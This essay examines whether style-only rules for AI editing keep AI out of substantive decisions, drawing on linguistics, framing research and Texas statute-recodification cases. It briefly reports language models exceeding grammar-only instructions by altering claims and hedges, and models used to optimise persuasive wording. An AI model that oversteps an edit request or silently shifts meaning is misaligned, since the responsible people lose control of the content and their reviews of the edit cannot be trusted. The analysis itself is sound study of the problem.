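# Can restricting AI to stylistic edits keep it out of substantive decisions?

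## What a style-only rule promises and how an edit can still reach a decision

A style-only rule lets an AI change the wording of a text but not its content or the decision that the text records or informs. Some laws and institutions already rely on such rules. The Transportation Appeal Tribunal of Canada's *Policy on the use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), for example, bars tribunal members from using AI to make their decisions but allows them to use it for linguistic purposes, "including correcting grammar and style". Such rules rest on the assumptions that an AI can confine its edits to wording and that wording alone does not influence the decision.

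For example, an official at a public funding agency might have to advise the director on how to run next year's grants round. After weighing complaints about last year's deadline, the official writes a recommendation that includes the sentence "The panel may consider late applications." Under the agency's style-only rule, the official may ask an AI tool to tidy the draft's prose, but not what to recommend. The director then reads the tidied version and approves or rejects it, and the panel works from the approved text.

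The tool is a language model, which the Canada Agricultural Review Tribunal's *Practice Note* (2026) describes as a type of AI that "processes and generates human-like text by analyzing large amounts of data". It receives instructions in ordinary sentences from the company that made it, the product's developer and the user. OpenAI ranks these instructions by authority so that the model can settle conflicts between them (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026).

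A spelling checker can do only what its programmers built it to do, but a language model asked to tidy a paragraph can rewrite all of it, and often only the wording of the request limits it to the smaller job. *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (Chen and Chen, 2026) tested requests of the sort people type. One was "Please polish this message before I send it. Keep its meaning." A stricter one began "Fix only the grammar, spelling and punctuation of this message." An agency could have either in mind when it writes a style-only rule, but the first leaves the model much more room to change the text.

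### What counts as style

A stylistic edit changes a text's grammar, wording, tone, order or layout and is intended to preserve its meaning. A substantive decision is a choice about what to require, allow, claim, recommend or conclude. Polishing means asking an AI to improve the writing in a finished text without changing its meaning, as the official does here.

A stylistic edit is defined by its aim, so an edit can be stylistic and still fail to achieve that aim. If an edit counted as stylistic only when it made no difference to anyone, a style-only rule would be safe by definition, leaving nothing to investigate.

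Professional editors draw a similar boundary, but it is less clean than the rule suggests. Editors Canada's *Definitions of editorial skills* separates structural editing, which it also calls "substantive editing", from stylistic editing and copy editing. In all cases the editor should try to make changes "without altering intended meaning". Yet stylistic editing includes clarifying meaning, eliminating euphemisms and establishing tone. An editor who clarifies a sentence with two possible readings has to pick one, and an editor who removes a euphemism has to decide what it stood for. Grammar and punctuation fall under copy editing, where such choices still come up, but less often. A rule that permits help with "grammar and style" allows both stylistic editing and copy editing.

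### Why people adopt the rule

The main reason for a style-only rule is responsibility. Members of the Canadian transportation tribunal are "solely responsible" for the decisions they make and write, and the Canada Agricultural Review Tribunal holds that parties have a right to a decision by a human. Much of the argument for the rule also depends on the order of events. At the Social Security Tribunal of Canada, according to *The Social Security Tribunal’s use of AI* (2026), AI edits or proofreads decisions that members have already written. If members have decided before the AI sees the text, it is hard to see how the AI could have influenced the decision.

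The rule also looks easy to check. A supervisor can compare the drafts from before and after the AI tidied them, which is simpler than reconstructing an official's reasoning to find out whether an AI swayed it. Grammar correction seems so harmless that NCAT, a tribunal in New South Wales, excludes technology that corrects spelling or grammar from the definition of generative AI in its fact sheet.

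Checking may not be so easy. Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, asked four language-processing researchers whether AI rewrites of scientific claims kept the original meaning. Across 282 claims, the researchers judged 81.8% of the rewrites consistent with the originals. They agreed that changes of meaning were uncommon, but disagreed about which rewrites had changed the meaning. A supervisor checking plain grammar fixes should have an easier time, because the sample contained none. It consisted of rewrites meant to sound more convincing or more cautious, and claims into which a model had inserted a single word. But the researchers were specialists comparing short passages, while the supervisor has two pages to check.

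Finally, the rule keeps the benefit of clear prose. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), UK adults wrote paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI assistance. Readers who did not know which was which rated the assisted paragraphs 9.5 points clearer on a 100-point scale. A ban on AI would give up that benefit. A looser policy would let the AI write the first draft. For example, a UK government answer on Parallel Parliament's *Ministers* mentions guidance on prompting AI for draft submissions to ministers, which officials must then read through for accuracy and relevance. The style-only rule is a compromise between the two, and it appeals largely because it seems to sacrifice so little.

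### Three routes from an edit to a decision

**The edit changes what the text says.** Suppose the AI returns "The panel will consider late applications." Some readers would call this firmer sentence better prose, but it has turned a permission into a commitment. Linguists call verbs such as "may" and "must" deontic modals when they express duty or permission. Replacing one with another changes the policy, because writers use them to distinguish a requirement from a recommendation, an expectation or a permission, as *The Deontic Gap* (2026) describes.

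Other rewordings do the same thing less obviously. "Late applications are eligible for consideration" leaves out who considers them. "The panel might consider late applications" reads as a guess about what the panel will do, when the official probably meant to give it the power to do so. The original sentence can be read either way, so an AI that removes the ambiguity has made a choice for the official.

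In that second reading, "may" is a hedge, a word that marks a claim as uncertain, and rewriting often changes or removes hedges. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five language models paraphrase single-sentence scientific findings. Depending on the model, between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases expressed a different degree of certainty from the source, according to an AI judge that the researchers had compared with human annotators. Across all the scientific and medical tasks, most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. Such a change can affect a decision, most plainly in medicine. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) gives the example of "possible pneumonia" becoming "pneumonia". A clinician may order more imaging for the first and start treatment at once for the second. A request to paraphrase invites more change than a request to tidy, so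 these rates probably overstate how often a grammar fix would change the certainty of the official's text.

**An edit can preserve a text's meaning and still change what readers conclude from it.** Suppose instead that the AI returns "The panel remains free to consider late applications." This gives the panel exactly the power it had before, as would "The panel may, at its discretion, consider late applications." But a director skimming a stack of recommendations could easily take the first version as encouragement and set aside staff time for late files, and take the second as a formality. Psychologists use the term framing effect for a change in people's judgements that comes from presenting the same facts in different words or order. A stylistic edit can change the order too. For example, the AI might move the sentence from the middle of a paragraph to the top of a list.

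How much room this route leaves seems to depend on how far the edit goes. Chen and Chen had small open-weight models polish online messages and then measured what other models, standing in for readers, could still infer about the sender. After polishing by the heaviest rewriter among them, Llama-3.1-8B, topic and sentiment came through almost intact, but the readers' ability to rank comments by toxicity fell to 42% of its level on the originals. With Qwen3-14B, which changed only about a tenth of the text, it stayed at 94%. An agency that sorts incoming complaints by how angry people are would care about that difference, even though a summary of each complaint's topic would read the same before and after. (One could reply that an insult is part of what a message says, in which case this is the first route again. The line between the two is not always sharp.)

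By contrast, Wu and colleagues found that polishing a scientific claim for grammar or fluency had little effect on how models judged it. They gave 11 models a claim with a table or figure and asked whether the evidence supported it. Rewriting the claim in a cautious tone moved nearly all the models towards "supported", whether or not the evidence did support it. The study therefore gives much more evidence that changes in tone sway a reader than that grammar fixes do. Neither study measured what human readers, such as the director, concluded from the edited text.

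**The responsible person approves wording they would not have chosen.** This time the AI returns "The panel will normally consider late applications." The official notices the change, understands it, briefly considers it and signs because it sounds sensible. But the official had spent an afternoon on the file without arriving at "normally", and would not have added it unprompted. The AI proposed a policy and a human approved it, which the style-only rule was supposed to prevent.

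Faithful wording can also reach a decision this way. If the official accepts "remains free to" because it reads smoothly, the director receives a recommendation with a warm tone the official didn't choose.

People seem to accept AI wording readily. Röttger and colleagues asked writers to edit an AI-generated paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and writers changed it only 23% of the time. In 63% of cases they preferred the AI version, with any edits, to the paragraph they had written themselves. These figures do not prove that the writers approved things they disagreed with. In about half of the cases where they preferred the AI text, they said it expressed their opinion better than their own had, and sometimes that must be true. The participants also had much less at stake than an official who answers to a director, and some of the paragraphs were generated from only a numerical rating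 or a few bullet points. Still, the rule relies on the responsible person to catch changes in meaning, and that safeguard is weaker if reviewers tend to like what they are reviewing.

### Compliance and sufficiency

Arguments about style-only rules tend to conflate two questions. The first is whether the AI makes only stylistic edits (compliance), and the second is whether perfect compliance would be enough to keep it from influencing the decision (sufficiency).

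Changing "may" to "will" breaks the style-only rule, and the obvious remedies are a better model, a narrower instruction or a more careful comparison of drafts. None of these helps with "remains free to", because that edit follows the rule. Wording that the official approves but would not have chosen can be either kind of edit, depending on whether it also changes the meaning.

Wikipedia's guideline on AI text lets editors use language models for basic copyedits to their own writing, subject to human review, but warns that models can "go beyond what you ask of them", according to the text reproduced in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026). *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A student essay ended by saying that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". A model told to fix only the grammar dropped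 "perhaps" and added a condition about implementing the cars efficiently. The prompt also included an expert's feedback on the essay, some of which may have been about content and so conflicted with the grammar-only instruction. The example shows a model breaking the rule, so it doesn't show what would happen if a model followed it.

One way to isolate sufficiency is to imagine replacing the AI with a human copy editor who never changes the meaning of a text. Any influence the edits still have on the decision is then a problem with the rule, not the AI. Some of the most useful evidence on sufficiency therefore doesn't involve AI. It comes from court cases over statutes that drafters reworded without intending any change, plain-language programmes that rewrote official texts, and experiments in which people read the same facts in different words. Evidence on compliance comes from measuring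 what AI systems change when told to edit only style, and from testing tighter instructions. The theory of meaning is relevant to both, because nobody can say whether an AI has complied unless there is some fact about whether two sentences mean the same thing.

Experiments with people who read AI-edited text are the hardest to classify as evidence about compliance or sufficiency. They measure distortion, a systematic difference that AI editing causes between what readers take from the edited text and what they take from the writer's own. Röttger and colleagues found that when a model received a writer's complete paragraph, readers' ratings of the text and its writer shifted by an average of 6.0 points out of 100 if the model was asked to "improve" it and 4.8 if asked to "rewrite" it. Such a shift could come from altered claims, which would be a failure of compliance, or from altered phrasing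 of the same claims, which would count against sufficiency. To separate the two, researchers need to check whether the edit changed the claims before they measure readers' responses.

An edit can also influence a reader too little to change the outcome. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, the cautious rewrites raised the share of runs in which a model answered "supported" by roughly 2 to 9 percentage points, yet most models did not become significantly less accurate. A shift of that size would make no difference to a director who already had a firm view of late applications, but it might matter to one who was undecided. It would matter more to an agency that sent every recommendation through the same model, because the shifts would tend to go in the same direction.

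## Whether wording can change while meaning stays fixed: the theory

A style-only rule requires the AI to preserve a text's meaning. Philosophers of language distinguish several things that a sentence conveys, and an edit can preserve one of them while changing another. An agency that adopts such a rule therefore has to decide which of them the AI must preserve.

### Four layers of meaning

The truth conditions of a sentence are the circumstances in which it would be true. Suppose the official's recommendation on late applications also reports what happened last year: "The panel funded 15 of the 60 late applications." If the AI changes this to "The panel funded almost none of the 60 late applications", it changes the truth conditions, and nobody would call the edit stylistic. Two sentences are logically equivalent if the truth of either guarantees the truth of the other.

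A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted rather than asserts. "Late applications delayed the round" and "It was late applications that delayed the round" are true in the same circumstances (leaving aside a hint in the second that nothing else contributed), but the second treats the delay as common knowledge and only identifies the cause. When both are negated, "Late applications did not delay the round" leaves open whether there was a delay, while "It was not late applications that delayed the round" still implies that there was one. A director who read the second wording and had heard nothing about a delay might simply accept that one occurred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) lists many words and constructions that carry presuppositions, including "know", "stop" and "before".

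The philosopher H. P. Grice introduced the term implicature for what someone means by saying something else. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to a party and she answers, "I have to work." She means that she isn't going, but she doesn't say so. The order in which a sentence lists events can also create an implicature. "The applicant missed the deadline and phoned the agency" and "The applicant phoned the agency and missed the deadline" have the same truth conditions if, as Grice thought, "and" means only that both things happened. But most readers would think the second applicant had warned the agency, because they expect writers to tell events in order. The encyclopedia entry *Conversational Implicature* lists "Be orderly" among the maxims that Grice thought speakers generally follow.

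Grice also thought that implicatures like Barb's usually depend on what people say, not on how they word it. Had she said "I've got to work", Alan would have drawn the same conclusion. So an AI that preserves what the official said will usually preserve what the official implied, which supports a style-only rule. But Grice allowed exceptions where the implicature comes from the manner of expression, such as its order, brevity or clarity, and stylistic edits change these features.

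In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied such an exception. "Girls are just as good as boys at math" and "Boys are just as good as girls at math" are true under the same conditions, but in each sentence the group named second sounds like the standard for the other. Participants who were better at detecting this implication were more likely to judge the second group naturally more skilled. In earlier research they describe, people asked directly rated such sentences as relatively egalitarian. So a supervisor comparing two drafts might well approve swapping the groups.

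The German logician Gottlob Frege identified a further layer, usually called tone or colouring, which affects a reader's attitude but not the truth of the sentence. One of his examples was "dog" and "cur". In the official's draft, "Applicants complained about the deadline" and "Applicants griped about the deadline" report the same event, but the second makes the applicants easier to dismiss. Frege also treated the contrast between "and" and "but" as tone. "The application was late but complete" suggests that the completeness makes up for the lateness, which "late and complete" does not. Grice's followers instead class "but" as a trigger of implicature, so specialists don't agree on the boundary between tone and implicature.

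### Should equivalent wording make a difference?

In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described a principle of rational choice called invariance, which holds that "different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference". They considered it so basic that theorists usually assumed it without stating it. If directors obeyed this principle, an AI that kept to equivalent wording could never change their decisions, and an agency would only have to make sure that the AI kept to such wording.

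People often violate this principle. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's examples, respondents chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer, and more chose radiation when the same statistics were given as deaths rather than survivors. The two psychologists concluded that people don't convert the outcomes into a standard form before choosing. They also concluded that nobody could defend the resulting inconsistency as rational, which would make a framing effect a fault in the reader.

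Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, replied that researchers had been using an incomplete notion of equivalence. A frame is one of several ways to describe the same thing. A director who reads a frame learns both the fact it states and that the writer chose to state it that way. Two frames are information equivalent only if the choice between them reveals nothing relevant to the decision, and logically equivalent frames can fail this test.

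"The panel funded 15 of the 60 late applications" and "The panel turned down 45 of the 60 late applications" are logically equivalent if the panel either funded or turned down each application. Suppose officials who favour leniency write "funded 15" 60% of the time, officials who oppose it do so 20% of the time, and both otherwise write "turned down 45". A director who initially considers both kinds of official equally likely to have written the draft should put the probability of a lenient author at 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%, after reading "funded 15", and at 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8), or about 33%, after reading "turned down 45".

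These percentages are invented, but the argument doesn't depend on them. In *Framing Effects and Rationality*, Sher and McKenzie make the general argument that if writers are more likely to choose frame A when some condition holds, then a reader who sees A has more reason to believe the condition holds than a reader who sees B. A director who values the official's opinion would discard evidence by ignoring the frame.

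The argument requires writers to have such habits, and Sher and McKenzie found them. In one experiment, participants rolled a die with black and white sides six times and described the result. When it came up black three times and white three times, 83% of participants reported the number of blacks if black was the rarer colour on the die, but only 36% if black was the more common one. In another experiment, participants who had read that a research team was impressive were more likely to report its successes when describing its record than those who had read that it was incompetent, although the success rate was the same in both cases.

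Readers make use of these habits. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, describe a study in which people valued a basketball player more after reading that the player "made 40% of shots" than after reading that the player "missed 60% of shots". The effect was much smaller among participants who knew a lot about basketball, presumably because they already knew how often a typical player scores. The same experts were as susceptible as anyone else to the framing of a medical treatment. A director who knows the usual success rate of late applications should be harder to sway with "funded 15", though perhaps not on other subjects.

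Information leakage does not explain every framing effect. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that its relevance to choices between a gamble and a sure thing is not well established. They suggest that some decision makers have no settled preference, in which case the frame can determine their choice without making it wrong. For example, a director torn between fairness to punctual applicants and generosity to late ones could reasonably choose either. Even if both choices are rational, the AI's wording could determine which one the director makes, so the style-only rule might not keep the AI out of the decision.

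### When the AI chooses the frame

Sher and McKenzie's defence of the reader assumes that the writer's beliefs or attitudes influenced the wording. Suppose instead that the official wrote "turned down 45" and the AI changed it to "funded 15" because it generally prefers positive statements. The new wording reveals nothing about the official. (McKenzie and colleagues point out that frames in psychology experiments are similarly uninformative when researchers assign them at random.) A director who knows that the AI made the change should stay at 50%, but one who doesn't will move to 75%, reasoning correctly from the false assumption that the official chose the words.

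Using the tool on some drafts also makes the others less informative. If half of all drafts go through an AI that always writes "funded 15", that wording will appear in 80% of drafts by lenient officials and 60% by strict ones. A director who knows this, but can't tell which drafts the AI edited, should put the probability that the author is lenient at only 57%. If an official reviews the AI's wording and keeps it, that restores some of the lost information, but only to the extent that officials with a different view would have changed it. Röttger and colleagues found that writers left most AI-generated paragraphs as they were.

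The agency is worse off if the AI's choice of frame depends on its own reading of the material. If a model tends to report successes when the rest of the draft makes the applicants look deserving, "funded 15" does carry information about the model's assessment, which the director would mistake for the official's. The AI would in effect have made a recommendation, even though every sentence in the text was still true.

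An agency could label drafts as AI-edited so that directors know to discount the wording. Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025), in *From preference shifts to information leaks*, report six experiments with 1,211 participants that give some reason to doubt this would work. The framing effect weakened consistently when the speaker and listener were in competition, but only occasionally when the speaker seemed less free to choose the frame. A label is a different cue from either of these, so directors might respond to it differently, but few of them will think of a proofreading tool as a competitor.

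### How much control does an editor have?

Suppose the recommendation has 40 sentences, and the supervisor who checks the AI's work would accept either of two versions of each. If the supervisor compares the drafts sentence by sentence, every combination passes, so there are 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) acceptable texts. Two versions per sentence is a low estimate, since Sher and McKenzie note that every meaningful statement has infinitely many logically equivalent variants, though most are badly written, such as "The cup is twice as full as a 1/8-full cup."

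But the AI's influence is limited by how much wording affects readers, not by the number of texts it can choose from. The editor has 40 bits of choice, one for each sentence, and a yes/no decision needs only one bit. If a single sentence had one acceptable version that led the director to approve and another that led the director to refuse, the editor could determine the outcome with that sentence alone. The editor would have no control, even with a trillion texts to choose from, if no acceptable version had any effect on the director.

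Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Information Design with Large Language Models*, model framing as shifting a reader's initial belief, which evidence can then refine. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), a reader facing a yes/no choice acts only if their belief exceeds a threshold. Together, these models show how wording could affect a director who will accept late applications only if more than 50% confident that they are worth the trouble. Wording that raises this confidence from 48% to 51% changes the decision, but a rise from 70% to 73% doesn't.

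The number of sentences does matter if the wording choices lean in one direction. Suppose each sentence has a slightly more favourable and a slightly less favourable version, and switching between them changes the odds of approval by 1%. If an even mixture gives a 50% chance of approval, choosing the favourable version every time raises the chance to about 55%. Choosing at random usually moves it by less than one percentage point, because most of the effects cancel out. Real readers don't add up sentences this neatly, but a consistent lean should still have more effect than random choices. An AI could lean consistently without trying to influence anyone, simply because it tends to choose upbeat phrasing. It could also be used to search for persuasive wording deliberately. Dütting and colleagues used language models to optimise framings for their effect on belief.

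Small shifts also accumulate across cases. Suppose AI editing raises the probability of approval from 50% to 53%, a figure chosen only for illustration because measured framing effects vary widely. An agency deciding 1,000 cases would then approve about 530 instead of 500. That is a net change of 30, but more decisions may have changed if some went the other way. It would be very hard to tell which applicants' results depended on the wording. The totals might not reveal the problem either, because the approval rates of two batches of 1,000 cases, each with the same 50% chance of approval per case, would differ by 3 percentage points or more almost one time in five.

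### Who decides what counts as style?

Someone has to decide which edits a style-only rule permits, and the available tests give different results. The phrases "funded 15" and "turned down 45" pass the test of logical equivalence but fail a test that McKenzie and colleagues attribute to the linguist Bart Geurts, which requires that one phrase can replace the other inside a longer sentence without changing its meaning. "It's good that the panel funded 15 of them" and "It's good that the panel turned down 45 of them" express nearly opposite opinions. McKenzie and colleagues doubt that this difference matters for rationality unless the phrases also convey different information. Whether they pass the test of information equivalence depends on how officials usually write.

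Tversky and Kahneman preferred to let the decision maker judge "upon reflection" whether two descriptions presented the same problem. But people still disagree after reflecting. McKenzie and colleagues cite two experiments in which Deborah Frisch asked people who had shown a framing effect whether they should have treated the two versions alike. In one experiment 69% said yes, and in the other 47% did.

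Logical equivalence is the most practical of these tests, since a supervisor can usually assess it by reading the two sentences. Information equivalence is closer to what the agency needs, but Sher and McKenzie's encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects* points out that establishing it requires empirical research into how people choose their words. No supervisor can do that research for every edit, so an agency will be tempted to test only for logical equivalence and assume that an edit that passes won't affect the decision.

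The choice can itself be a substantive decision. Suppose the agency's style guide tells the AI to prefer positive statements, which is common advice for clear writing. Every report on late applications will then give the number funded instead of the number turned down, and directors may become more generous to late applicants without anyone proposing it. If the AI decides which edits are stylistic, it makes choices like this one unsupervised, but the tool saves much less time if an official has to classify every edit. Committees that reword court rules in plain language face the same difficulty and have needed their own test for substance.

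A defender of the rule could accept all of this and still reply that most edits are harmless. Correcting "recieve" conveys nothing to the director about late applications. Tversky and Kahneman observed that listeners quickly convert much of what they hear into an abstract form that no longer distinguishes active from passive sentences. McKenzie and colleagues, however, list the choice between active and passive among those that can leak information. But a leak matters only if it bears on the decision, and usually it won't. Banning the AI also wouldn't give the director neutral prose. The official's own draft contains frames, and Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in a review of the psychology of framing, call framing an unavoidable feature of communication.

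The boundary between stylistic and substantive edits can also be useful without being sharp. An agency could let the AI correct spelling and subject-verb agreement, forbid it to change numbers or words such as "may" and "must", and have the official decide on anything in between. People would still argue about the middle category, but those arguments wouldn't cast doubt on the spelling corrections. Asking the AI to polish a draft would leave the official far more of these in-between edits to decide on than asking it to fix the grammar.

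## Court cases on statutes reworded without intent to change the law

Legislatures applied style-only rules to their own statutes long before anyone applied them to AI. Over the decades, a legislature passes thousands of acts that overlap, use dated language and are hard to find. Recodification replaces them with a reorganised and reworded code, and legislators usually declare when they enact it that the law hasn't changed. Most people then use only the new text, but occasionally a party to a lawsuit notices that its meaning differs from the old one's, and a court has to decide which to follow.

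The Texas programme closely resembles the funding agency's rule. Since the 1960s, expert human editors at the Texas Legislative Council, an agency that works for the legislature, have redrafted the state's statutes topic by topic. The council has to make the statutes clearer and easier to use, but by law it "may not alter the sense, meaning, or effect" of any of them. The legislators, who are responsible for the content, then vote on the result.

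### Fleming Foods v. Rylander

Owen (1999) wrote the Texas Supreme Court's opinion in *Fleming Foods of Texas, Inc. v. Rylander*, a dispute over one of these redrafts. Under the old sales-tax statute, people could claim a refund from the state if they had paid the tax "directly to the state". Buyers normally pay sales tax to the seller, who passes it on, so a buyer who had paid too much had to recover the money from the seller or get the seller to sign over its right to a refund. In 1981 the legislature replaced this statute with a new Tax Code and declared that "no substantive change in the law is intended by this Act". The new Code omitted the words "directly to the state" and allowed "the person who paid the tax" to file the claim.

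The Comptroller, the state official in charge of taxes, kept a regulation that still required buyers to seek refunds through their sellers. The difference mattered after the Comptroller audited Fleming, a wholesale grocer, and billed it for $353,996.57 in unpaid tax. Fleming replied that it had overpaid tax on exempt packing materials for several years. Its sellers had signed over their refund rights, but some did so after the four-year limit for claims had passed. Fleming and the Comptroller had agreed to extend that limit, but none of the sellers had joined the agreements. Some of Fleming's claims were therefore too late unless it could make them in its own right rather than through its sellers.

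Two lower courts ruled against Fleming. The court of appeals accepted that the new wording clearly favoured the company but applied the old rule because of the legislature's declaration. The Texas Supreme Court reversed that decision.

Owen first considered whether a judge could read the new text as meaning the same as the old. The court had done this a year earlier in *Jones v. Fowler*, where a recodification had shortened "six months immediately preceding" to "six months preceding". The Tax Code did not allow such a reading, because nothing in it limited refunds to people who paid the state directly, and several sections, read together, implied that any taxpayer could claim one.

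The court therefore had to choose between clear provisions about refunds and a general statement that nothing had changed. It chose the provisions, partly because the legislature had repealed the old statute instead of keeping it in force and directing that it prevail in any conflict. Owen also pointed out that the legislature had passed an amendment in 1983 allowing taxpayers to agree to longer deadlines for refund claims, which fitted the new wording much better than the old.

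The main argument was that if a repealed statute could override a clear new one, nobody could rely on any provision in a code without looking up its predecessor and comparing the two. The court had rejected that burden in 1922, when it described the old volumes of legislation as practically inaccessible to ordinary citizens. Ten legislators had filed a brief arguing that the old law should apply whenever a recodification changed something by mistake, since otherwise the whole recodification programme would suffer. Owen sympathised but thought their solution would do far more harm.

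The ruling gave Fleming and other buyers in its position the right to claim refunds from the state. The trial court still had to decide whether Fleming was owed any money.

Fleming Foods is mainly a failure of compliance, because the editors had to preserve the statute's meaning and didn't. But two features of the case are also relevant to what a better-supervised editor could get away with.

Under Owen, judges could depart from clear text if it contained an obvious mistake, such as a typographical error that dropped a word, or if following it literally would be absurd. The new refund provision was grammatical and sensible, so it met neither condition. A language model asked to tidy a paragraph usually returns fluent text, so few of its changes in meaning would qualify as obvious mistakes.

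The other is the role of approval. Owen stressed that the legislature, not the Council, enacts the codes, so the words had legal force whoever had drafted them. But legislators have little reason to search a long bill for new policy when it is labelled a restatement of existing law. The label was meant to protect the substance, but it may have made them less likely to notice a change. An official who gets a draft back from a "proofreading" tool has similarly little reason to check whether its substance has changed.

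### The legislature's attempts to reverse the decision

In 2001 legislators passed a bill, HB 2809, to undo the ruling. According to the Office of House Bill Analysis (2001), it directed courts to give a recodified statute its earlier meaning even if the new text was clear and impossible to reconcile with the old. If a court found no direct evidence that the legislature had intended a change, it would have to treat the change like a typographical error. The bill extended the exception that Owen had allowed for obvious mistakes to mistakes that nobody could see from the text.

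HB 2809 also dealt with the word "person", which Texas's general statute on how to read its codes defines to include government bodies. Some appeal courts had concluded that when a code made a "person" liable, people could sue the state, which is normally immune. They applied this even to recodified provisions, without checking whether the government had been liable under the earlier law. An editor could therefore expose the state to lawsuits by using the code's standard vocabulary. Similarly, if an AI at the funding agency changed "people who send us late forms" to "late applicants", and the agency's manual gave every "applicant" a right of appeal, the edit would create a right that the official never considered.

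Another part of the bill would have let the Council make small corrections without a vote. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2001) lists the safeguards. The editor, called a revisor, would have to publish every proposed change with the words to be added or deleted, explain its purpose and consider public comments. If unsure whether the law allowed a change, the revisor would have to leave the text alone and put the change into a bill.

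The House Research Organization's *Establishing legislative intent for nonsubstantive revisions of statutes* (2001) reports the argument by supporters of this arrangement that any change by the revisor would be nonsubstantive by definition, because the revisor would have no authority to make substantive changes. Opponents replied that a revisor could change the law inadvertently. The opponents had the stronger argument, since the Council's revision had changed the refund rule even though the Council had no authority to change it.

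Governor Rick Perry vetoed the bill, but its provision on "person" became law in 2001 as part of other legislation. Since then, Texas courts may not infer from that word alone that the state has given up its immunity. The general instruction to ignore rewording did not become law.

Legislators tried again in 2009 with HB 4126 in the House and SB 2038 in the Senate, which were slightly stricter than the first bill. They would have required a court to give an omission or change "no effect" unless it found direct *express* evidence that the legislature meant to alter the law. The House Research Organization's *Interpretation and application of nonsubstantive recodification bills* (2009) records the supporters' argument that experts draft and vet the codes to make sure nothing changes, so the bill would only confirm what was already true. Opponents said that citizens couldn't rely on the law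 if its meaning differed from its plain wording.

The Texas House took up the Senate's bill, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2038*, in place of its own (Legiplex). The bill passed the Senate 30 to 0 and the House 147 to 0, but Governor Perry vetoed it on 29 May 2009. In a message quoted in Whittaker's *Whatever Happened to SB 2038?* (2009), Perry wrote that people may argue about how to interpret the words of a statute, but "they may not debate what those words are". Whittaker objected that courts had always considered what legislators intended.

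None of the three bills became law, so the rule from Fleming Foods remained in force. The votes leave little doubt about what the legislature wanted. According to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2009), the 2001 bill had also passed almost unanimously. But the court had held that the 1981 legislators' intention to leave the law unchanged, which it never disputed, couldn't override the words they enacted.

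A critic of the 2009 bill, writing on SCOTXblog, a blog about the Texas Supreme Court, suggested that instead of changing how courts read statutes, the legislature should make no other changes to a statute's text when it recodifies it. Drafters could put meaningful changes in a separate bill, and no one would need to worry about the rest. That would have saved the refund rule but would give up most of the benefit of rewriting old laws in modern English.

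### Entergy Gulf States v. Summers

Texans on both sides of the 2009 debate had a second case in mind. John Summers was injured at an Entergy power plant while working for a maintenance company that Entergy had hired. Under Texas law, employers who provide workers' compensation insurance are generally immune from lawsuits over injuries at work. A "general contractor" who insures its subcontractors' employees gets the same protection. Entergy had paid for the insurance that covered Summers, and it claimed to be a general contractor even though it owned the plant.

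The Texas Supreme Court ruled for Entergy in 2007. The Austin Chronicle's *Justice and Worker Safety* (2007) reported that Becky Moeller, president of the Texas AFL-CIO, a federation of labour unions, complained that the court had relied on "an obscure, 15-year-old nonsubstantive recodification of the Labor Code". Some legislators were surprised by the ruling. The chairman of the House Insurance Committee wanted to examine how the court treated recodifications, according to SCOTXblog's *Quorum Report*. The court reheard the case and ruled for Entergy again in 2009, by six votes to three.

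Entergy is a weaker example than Fleming Foods, because on rehearing the justices focused on a 1989 rewording, which was part of an overhaul openly meant to change the law. Before then, the law defined a subcontractor's work as work that a prime contractor "has contracted with another party to perform". This implied that the prime contractor worked for somebody else, such as the owner of the plant. Legislators removed the phrase in 1989. Willett agreed with the result in a separate opinion in *Entergy Gulf States, Inc. v. John Summers* and treated the removal as decisive. Willett accepted that the legislators might not have intended to let owners act as general contractors, but thought that judges couldn't put back words that legislators had taken out.

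In *Entergy Gulf States, Inc. v. John Summers*, O'Neill wrote for the three dissenters and gave the omission much less weight. The 1989 bill was 321 pages long. Some parts showed deleted text struck through, but the part with the definitions was written afresh and showed no deletions. O'Neill found it hard to believe that the legislature would make such a sweeping change so subtly, and thought the drafters had probably dropped the phrase because the definition of a general contractor already implied it.

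The justices had both versions and years of legal argument to draw on, and they still disagreed about whether the deletion changed policy or only tidied the text. A supervisor who compares an official's draft with an AI's version will usually have an easier task, because the official can explain what the draft meant, if they are available and remember.

### The 1874 revision and Section 1983

The most consequential American example is the Revised Statutes, the first official codification of federal law, which Congress enacted in 1874. The commissioners who prepared it had changed the substance of so many laws that Congress hired another lawyer, Thomas Jefferson Durant, to restore the original meaning in their draft, but some changes remained.

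Two of the revisers' changes affected a civil rights law that Congress had passed in 1871 in response to Ku Klux Klan violence. Its first section, now known as Section 1983, is the main law under which people sue state and local officials for violating their federal rights. The original allowed suits over rights secured by the Constitution, and the revisers changed this to rights secured by "the Constitution and laws". They also left out a clause that made officials liable "notwithstanding" any state law, custom or usage to the contrary.

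The added words decided *Maine v. Thiboutot* in 1980. The Thiboutots argued that Maine's calculation of their welfare benefits broke the federal Social Security Act. Their claim rested on a statute, not on the Constitution, so the 1871 wording would not have covered it. The US Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the claim could go ahead. The majority found the history inconclusive and read "and laws" literally. Justice Powell argued in dissent that the revisers had meant only laws about equal rights, and that nobody in 1874 had suggested allowing claims under every federal statute. Later decisions have made it harder to show that a particular statute creates a right that individuals can enforce, but in *Health and Hospital Corporation of Marion County v. Talevski* (2023) the Court reaffirmed that "laws" isn't restricted to a special group of statutes.

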